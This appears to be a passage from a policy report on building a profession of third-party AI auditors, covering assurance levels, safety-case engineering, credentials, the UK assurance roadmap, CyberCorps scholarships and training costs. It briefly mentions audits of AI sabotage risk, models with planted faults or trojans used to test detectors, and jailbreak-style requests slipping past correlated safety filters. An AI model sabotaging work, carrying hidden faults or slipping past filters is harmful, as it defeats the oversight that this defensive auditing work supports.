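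Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, check whether an outsider or an employee could steal the model's parameters. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Another specialist reviews the company's internal use of the model by finding out which systems its coding agents can reach, who approves their actions, and whether the promised hacking test took place before staff started using the model.

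Interviews help to show whether people follow the written rules. A good interviewer asks an engineer to describe the last release, which reveals more than asking whether the company follows its policy. The team then compares the answers with a random sample of records. If a share q of release decisions lacked the required approval, the chance that a sample of n decisions includes at least one of them is

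1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 5%, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report, and the auditor records any objections that remain. She has to explain in the report what the team did not examine and where it relied on the developer's word. "We found no sign in three weeks that the model can carry out a novel attack" is a much narrower claim than "the model is safe", and readers who never see the evidence depend on her to make the difference clear.

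Afterwards the auditor checks that the developer has fixed the faults. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident when it happens, and using software to watch for daily changes. If changes to the model mean that a conclusion may no longer hold, the auditor should downgrade or withdraw that conclusion.

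### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The skills in the table follow from the methods they list for each level. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Skills added | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
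| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Safety testing, document review, interviewing | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | That their samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Interpretability, statistics, checking safety cases | $1 million or more |
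| AAL-3 | Several years | All internals, training data and decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring equipment works | Tracking computing use, automated monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and hardware samples | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Cryptography, hardware forensics, arms-control methods | Several million dollars a year |

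The biggest change in the work comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower levels, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness, and can start from the documents the company gives them. At the higher levels they also look for deliberate deception, so they have to work out what the company has left out. One way is to compare the computing the company has available with the computing it can explain. Suppose it has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 36.5 million chip-days a year. If its declared projects used 33 million and the chips stood idle for 1.5 million, 2 million chip-days remain unexplained. That is only about 5.5% of the total, but it is the same as running 20,000 chips for 100 days, which could be enough for a large secret training run.

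Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, though some METR staff contributed to their paper. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could gain some of the continuous access that AAL-3 requires, depending on what the companies let them see.

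At $2,000 per person-day, the cost estimate for AAL-1 covers 150–300 person-days of work, and the estimate for AAL-2 covers at least 500. An AAL-1 audit would probably satisfy Illinois's law.

### Finding enough auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to increase the supply of auditors. Everyone would learn the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as alignment, control or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role. The programme would also give extra training to doctoral students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. Training them is probably the quickest way to find more specialists, but some of the students will hope to work for the developers they examine.

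The paper's model for an "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. A similar body for AI would set standards, have a separate team repeat some audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments might appoint its board so that no single government could control it. Supervision wouldn't guarantee good work. PCAOB staff estimated that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, although inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits.

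Ordinary independence rules may not suit a market as small as AI auditing. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. A specialist firm would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%. If only eight developers need audits, the market has room for one such firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest either setting a higher threshold for AI or using audit firms that also do other work.

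### The risk engineer inside the company

A risk-management engineer works for the developer and helps make its systems safe. An auditor checks that work and so must not have done any of it. The engineer writes hazard analyses, which set out how harm could happen and what would prevent it, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Car and aircraft makers have employed such engineers for decades, and AI developers can use some of their methods.

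The main standard for the safety of car electronics, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions. An engineer rates each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it matters (E, from 1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C, from 1 to 3). The standard's table amounts to adding up the ratings:

S + E + C = 10 requires the strictest measures, and 7 the mildest.

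A total below 7 requires only normal quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. An engineer at an AI company could rate a programming agent in much the same way. If the agent can delete a database in two seconds, nobody has time to stop it, so the agent gets the worst rating for C even if an employee is watching. The method works less well against attackers, because E describes how often a situation normally arises, and an attacker can create that situation on purpose.

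A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that happens when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a white lorry for open sky. Most failures of AI models are like this, so it is probably the more useful of the two standards for an AI company.

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe expect a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't show this, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine safeguards and work out how often all of them would fail:

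P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose a chatbot has two filters, each of which misses 1% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one request in 10,000. But if the developer trained them on the same examples, half of the requests that get past one filter may also get past the other. Both would then miss one request in 200, 50 times as many. Aircraft makers reduce this problem by using different hardware and software for backup systems, and AI developers could similarly build their filters from different models and data.

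Engineers also have to redo the analysis when the system changes. Dominic Gates reported in The Seattle Times in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis of a flight-control system on the 737 MAX assumed the system could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees. Two crashes involving this system killed 346 people.

A safety case can go wrong if its writers look only for evidence that supports it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that work on the aircraft's safety case suffered from a widespread assumption that it was safe anyway. An AI developer's auditor should therefore look for evidence that the developer's safety case is wrong.

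### What the certificates test

| Credential | Who can get it | What it tests | Practical test on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA, from ISACA | People who already hold an audit qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions: AI operations 46%, governance and risk 33%, audit tools 21% | No |
| AIGP, from IAPP | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions on AI basics, law, development and use | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Varies; PECB's full title needs five years' work experience and 300 hours of auditing | Planning and running an audit of a company's AI management | No |
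| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Anyone who completes the training | Applying the audit criteria for a particular law or scheme | None apparent |
| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Practitioners, as members | No established exam apparent | None apparent |

The AAIA (Advanced in AI Audit) is the best fit for experienced auditors who need to learn about AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, awards it only to people who hold its CISA certificate or certain accounting or internal-audit qualifications, so even an excellent machine-learning researcher can't get it without one of these. The AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional) comes from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and mainly suits people who manage AI inside a company.

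ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Training companies such as PECB sell courses, usually five days long, for people who want to lead audits against it. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including the competence of their audit teams. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, is developing a scheme to accredit these organisations. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company has processes for managing risk, but it provides little information about how dangerous its models are.

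ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes detailed audit criteria and trains people to apply them. The algorithmic auditors' association began in 2023 with plans for a code of conduct, a curriculum and certification.

These credentials are useful for the large part of an audit that concerns records, rules and procedures, but they can't show that someone can find a hidden fault in a model. Cybersecurity has a better test of practical skill. Candidates for the OSCP, a certificate for penetration testers, get almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another 24 to write a report. An exam for AI auditors could give candidates a model with a planted fault and a file of company records with an approval missing. The examiners would know the right answers, as NIST did when it tested trojan detectors.

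### What practitioners say they need

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, testing, standards or training. They broadly agreed that assurance takes technical, legal and risk-management skills, and that a team of specialists is better than a team of generalists with shallow knowledge of everything. They disagreed about what an audit is. People from financial services wanted to reserve the word for examinations with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for what they sell.

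Groves and colleagues also define "third-party" more strictly than Brundage and colleagues do. They count an auditor as a third party only if it has no contract with the company it examines, and call an auditor with such a contract a second party. By this definition, Illinois's audits will be second-party because the developer hires and pays the auditor. Groves and colleagues admit that the line is often unclear, but readers of an "independent audit" should still check who paid for it.

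The paper's seven recommendations include certificates with separate tracks for different specialities, and standards for particular types of system and use. Both make sense, since auditing a bank's credit model requires different knowledge from testing whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks. The paper also recommends that standards and training show how assurance supports clients' business goals. This may win customers where no law requires an audit, but it could also encourage auditors to see a favourable report as part of the service they sell. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and people who already work in the field stand to gain if it becomes a recognised profession.

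### The UK's roadmap and its £11 million fund

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compares three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying specific processes such as a bias test, and accrediting whole firms. DSIT chose to start with individuals because it considers the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two. But it says setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature".

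DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and not practical enough. No existing certificate came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills different roles require, and list the information auditors need from their clients.

The consortium began an initial year of work in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). Other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. techUK expects certification to begin with AI auditing (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). Several members know how to build a profession, but some also sell related services. For example, BCS registers IT professionals and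 has promoted a survey in which 82% of respondents wanted registration for people in high-impact AI roles (Engineering Council). None of the core members specialises in testing frontier models.

DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with applications to open in spring 2026. Most of that money seems to have gone to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. In January the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If the £10.5 million comes out of the fund, only £500,000 remains for anyone else. In September, techUK's *One year on* still described the fund as opening for applications, so there may yet be a competition or more money.

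The contract is due to run for four years from April 2026. The work includes research on how to measure AI systems' performance and help for companies that develop assurance products, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement website. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying no other supplier was technically suitable. NPL is a reasonable choice, because auditors can't compare two models reliably if nobody knows how accurate the tests are. But a single four-year contract supports fewer approaches than a competition among universities and small firms would have.

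DSIT estimates that about 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK. Most of them probably deal with ordinary business uses of AI, because few companies build frontier models. A skills framework designed around this majority could improve audits of hiring or medical software but do little for audits of frontier developers.

### When to start licensing auditors

A certificate shows that someone has passed a test, while a licence is a legal condition for doing the work. The main reason to introduce licences early is that developers choose their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones. A strict report pays for the auditor only if

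r × F > d × V,

where r is the chance that an official check exposes a lenient report, F is what exposure would cost the auditor, d is the added risk of losing the client after a strict report, and V is the value of that client's future fees. Suppose V is $5 million and d is 30%, so strictness costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If officials check one report in ten, F has to exceed $15 million. A small firm couldn't pay a fine of that size, but losing its licence might deter it.

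Evidence from India suggests that licensing auditors is not enough to make them report honestly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who had official approval but often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them together.

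An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central payment fairly easily. Repeat measurements would be harder to interpret. Two honest teams can get different results when they test a model for dangerous abilities, because one may be better at getting the model to use them. Repeat checks would work well for simpler facts, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release.

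The main danger of early licensing is that it locks in weak methods. An exam written in 2023 might have required auditors to use TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose scores researchers later found to track general capability closely. DSIT cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If a licence required one of those metrics, auditors would have to keep using it until officials changed the rules.

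Governments can reduce this danger by basing auditors' licences on their conduct first and their methods later. Rules on independence, disclosure and record-keeping don't depend on which tests are currently best, and a regulator can start to assign auditors and repeat some of their checks without prescribing a method. Certificates of technical skill could be voluntary at first and expire after two or three years, so that examiners can drop outdated methods. Requirements for long experience should wait, because hardly anyone has spent five years testing frontier models.

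## Training that governments pay for in return for public service

Since 2001 the US government's CyberCorps programme has paid for the degrees of more than 5,000 cybersecurity specialists who agreed to work in the public sector afterwards. It is probably the best large precedent for training AI auditors at public expense. Most of its graduates found suitable jobs, but the government's hiring freezes in 2025 left some facing large debts.

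### What CyberCorps pays and what students owe

NSF runs CyberCorps with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency. NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. The 2026 rules in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* set the stipend at $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. The scholarship also covers tuition and required fees, and provides $6,000 a year for books, travel and professional certificates. Students must be US citizens or permanent residents and can receive support for up to three years.

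Graduates then have to work in government cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They can also work for a state, a national laboratory or certain nonprofits, but the law sets a target of at least 70% of graduates going to federal executive agencies. If they don't start a qualifying job within 18 months, the scholarship becomes a loan, with interest from the day they received the money.

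According to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), the programme grew from 31 students in 2001 to a total of 6,146 by October 2025, of whom 5,341 had graduated. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was about $72 million. The National Security Agency has hired the most graduates, 846.

### Placement, retention and cost

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates found a qualifying job, but this leaves out 410 who were still looking. Including them gives

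4,724 placed / (4,959 + 410) = 88%.

Some of the 410 had only just graduated, so 88% is probably too low. NSF's year-by-year figures also add up to several hundred fewer placements than its total, so neither percentage is exact. Of the graduates who found work, 82% found it within six months.

It is much harder to tell how long graduates stay in government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) that only 32–50% of graduates had answered OPM's surveys, too few for a reliable estimate. In a later survey of people who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, just over half of the 440 who answered had stayed in their first position for more than three years. Moving to a different position in the same agency counted as leaving, so the survey understates how many stay in government. But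 people who have left government may be less likely to answer.

In a survey, 72% of supervisors rated the graduates above other employees in similar jobs. That doesn't show how many would have joined the government without a scholarship. Universities have to pick students who are already committed to the field, so the share who joined because of the scholarship may be well below the programme's placement rate. Nobody seems to have compared recipients with rejected applicants, as economists have done for medical research grants.

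GAO reports that the programme had awarded about $621 million for 4,707 students by early 2022, or $132,000 each. Many of them were still studying, so the full cost per graduate was higher. Under the 2026 rules, universities can also claim up to $12,000 a year per student for staff and other costs. If tuition is $20,000 a year, a two-year master's degree costs

2 × ($37,000 + $6,000 + $12,000 + $20,000) = $150,000.

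### The hiring freezes of 2025

Students were having more trouble meeting employers even before the freezes. Student attendance at the January job fair rose from 835 in 2024 to 946 in 2025, while the number of agency representatives fell from 426 to 338.

Defense One (2025) reports that from February 2025, NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies cancelled job offers to CyberCorps students. The 18-month limit still applied, and some students feared debts of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. In November, OPM promised to work with NSF on a "mass deferment" of the deadlines (Nextgov/FCW, *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students*, 2025). This gave graduates more time but did not cancel what they owed. NSF stopped enrolling new students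 in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

Hiring has since recovered somewhat. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which had hired 135 CyberCorps graduates by October 2025, was rebuilding its workforce in September 2026 after the previous year's cuts. But DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance. University staff who run CyberCorps had already asked for shorter clearance waits and places for more doctoral students, according to Georgetown's CSET.

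In CyberCorps's early years, OPM's agreements with students released them from their service obligation if no federal job was available. Under the current rules, students bear the risk that the government decides not to hire them. Any similar scheme for AI auditors should include the old clause, since demand for AI auditors depends on laws that legislators may repeal. Otherwise cautious students will stay away, and a sudden cut in hiring will penalize those who counted on a government job.

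### CyberAICorps

In February 2026 NSF renamed the programme CyberAICorps and widened it to cover AI. Universities can apply under a cybersecurity or an AI focus area. Students in the cybersecurity area take at least four cybersecurity courses and two on AI, while those in the AI area take at least four AI courses and two on cybersecurity. NSF does not require a course on testing or auditing AI in either area.

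The first 14 awards followed on 28 July 2026 (MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*). Judging by the titles NSF lists, most projects will teach students to use AI to defend computer systems. No title mentions auditing or evaluation. The programmes closest to either are probably Vanderbilt University's on secure and trustworthy AI and the University of Central Florida's on secure AI for space and defence. NSF did not list the amounts, but each award is capped at $2.5 million. If all 14 received the maximum, the $35 million total would pay for about 230 two-year master's degrees.

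CyberCorps has funded some teaching that is more relevant. One of NSF's AI institutes is developing six courses, including one on alignment and one on how well AI resists deliberate manipulation. Each can run for a ten-week term or as a short course, and other universities could adopt them. NSF and the National Security Agency have also sponsored a programme of study on securing AI systems throughout their life cycle.

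Graduates of these programmes could do part of an AI audit well, especially checking whether somebody could steal a model or misuse a coding agent's access. Some CyberCorps graduates already work as IT auditors. But most graduates would still have to learn audit methods and how to judge a safety test. NSF could fund courses in these skills cheaply through CyberAICorps, which also offers grants of up to $500,000 for new teaching.

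The service rule fits AI auditing less well. Graduates could work for CAISI or a state regulator, but Illinois relies on private auditors, and a job with a private auditor would not normally count as government service. A scheme meant to supply Illinois's auditors would have to accept such jobs or assume that graduates will move to audit firms after their service.

### Scholarships paid for by fines

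The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and required it to spend the penalties it collects on merit scholarships for accounting students. Congress has to approve the spending each year. The PCAOB awarded the first scholarships in 2011, each worth $10,000 for one year of a degree. Recipients owe no service and don't have to become auditors.

The penalty from one large case can fund many scholarships. In 2024 KPMG's Dutch firm agreed to pay $25 million, largely because hundreds of its staff had cheated on internal training tests. That amount would cover 2,500 scholarships of $10,000 each.

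The same method would raise far less for AI because there are few AI companies to fine. Illinois's maximum fine for a first missed audit is $1 million, which would pay for only six master's students at CyberCorps's cost per student. A year without violations would bring in nothing, so fines could only supplement a training budget. The PCAOB's scheme also adds few auditors if most winners would have finished their accounting degrees anyway.

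### How nuclear inspectors qualify

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hires its inspectors first and trains them on full pay. New reactor inspectors usually take up to two years to qualify. They study the regulations, accompany experienced inspectors, and take technical courses that include practice on control-room simulators in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They can do limited work alone after the basic stage, but must pass an oral board to qualify fully. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the nuclear industry pays for most of the training but does not choose the inspectors.

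This arrangement would suit government AI evaluators well. Trainees have a job from the start and never risk a scholarship debt, although a government can still lay them off. An AI regulator could also let trainees run standard tests before it trusts them to judge a company's safety case. Trainees could use models with planted faults as a simulator.

The NRC also normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at the same plant. The limit for evaluators embedded at AI developers would probably have to be much shorter. Their training would also go out of date faster, because a reactor can run for decades with much the same design, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times during a two-year course.

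### Short fellowships

AI safety already has much faster training, mostly paid for by philanthropists. MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs people with experienced safety researchers for about three months, and some fellows continue for another six months or more. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of MATS. In 2026 fellows received a stipend of around $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and computing. ARENA, a course of about a month, teaches the engineering skills for safety research, including how to build evaluations.

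MATS has reported that about 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety, some at AISI and others at developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS selects people who already want to do this work, so the figure is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect. Many alumni would need further training before they could lead an audit, because a three-month research project doesn't teach someone how to examine a company.

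Fellowships can recruit people for the companies that auditors will examine. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of the first group in its own fellowship joined the company full time. A government that wanted fellows to become auditors would have to ask them to spend some years in public or independent work, a commitment that MATS does not ask for.

### The pay gap

AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, or roughly $195,000. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI often advertise salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers, and usually add company shares. Some people will accept lower pay for a public job, but a gap of more than $100,000 a year will make it hard to keep staff.

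A service obligation helps only while leaving is expensive. Ignoring tax and interest, a graduate gains by leaving at once and repaying the scholarship if

G × n > D,

where G is the extra pay elsewhere, n is the number of years she owes and D is the debt. With a debt of $150,000 and two years to serve, she gains if another employer pays over $75,000 a year more. NSF found that CyberCorps graduates with master's degrees earned an average of $87,539, so an offer above about $163,000 would be enough. A developer could also repay the debt for her as a signing bonus.

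Few CyberCorps students have left this way so far. About 5% of all students who enrolled had to repay, including some who dropped out of their degrees. Students who can test frontier models would probably get more tempting offers. Higher public salaries may therefore do more to keep them than a longer service obligation, which would also deter good applicants.

### What it would cost to train 100 auditors

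The cost of training auditors depends on how many trainees end up doing the work. Let T be the cost of training each entrant, s the share who become qualified auditors, and P the cost of a supervised first year of audit work. Then

cost of 100 auditors = 100 × (T / s + P).

The scholarship costs in the table come from existing programmes, and the other figures are assumptions. P is $100,000 in every row, which is half the cost of employing a trainee, because trainees do some useful work. The regulator's trainees also spend their first year only training, which costs $200,000 each in pay and overheads and $50,000 in courses. Fellows already have strong machine-learning skills, and someone else has paid for their degrees.

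| Route | T | s | Entrants needed | Total cost | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year master's with service, like CyberCorps | $150,000 | 70% | 143 | $31M | 3.5 |
| Training on the job at a regulator, like the NRC | $250,000 | 80% | 125 | $41M | 2 |
| Three-month fellowship, like MATS | $50,000 | 40% | 250 | $23M | 1.5 |
| One-year scholarship without service, like the PCAOB's | $10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | $20M | 2.5 |

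The times include six months to find a job after a degree and three months after a fellowship. The PCAOB-style route looks cheapest because students or their families pay for most of the degree. It also needs 1,000 students, which is far too many for a small profession.

Fellowships are the fastest route, and they are cheaper than full scholarships as long as enough fellows become auditors. If developers hired so many fellows that the share becoming auditors (s) fell from 40% to 20%, the cost would rise to $35 million. If a hiring freeze halved the share for the CyberCorps-style route, its cost would rise to $53 million, though graduates would repay some of that.

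Differences in how long people stay could also reverse the ranking. If the regulator's auditors stayed for six years and former fellows for two, training would cost about $69,000 per year of work for the auditors and $113,000 for the fellows. Those lengths are guesses, so a government should record retention from the start, which CyberCorps did poorly.

All four routes also need experienced people to supervise the first year of work. If there were 20 supervisors, about the number of full-time auditors that Illinois's law may require, and each could take two trainees, only 40 people could do their supervised year at once. The last of the 100 trainees would then finish two years later than the table shows. A government could avoid most of this delay by starting with 20 to 40 trainees and training more if new laws require deeper audits.
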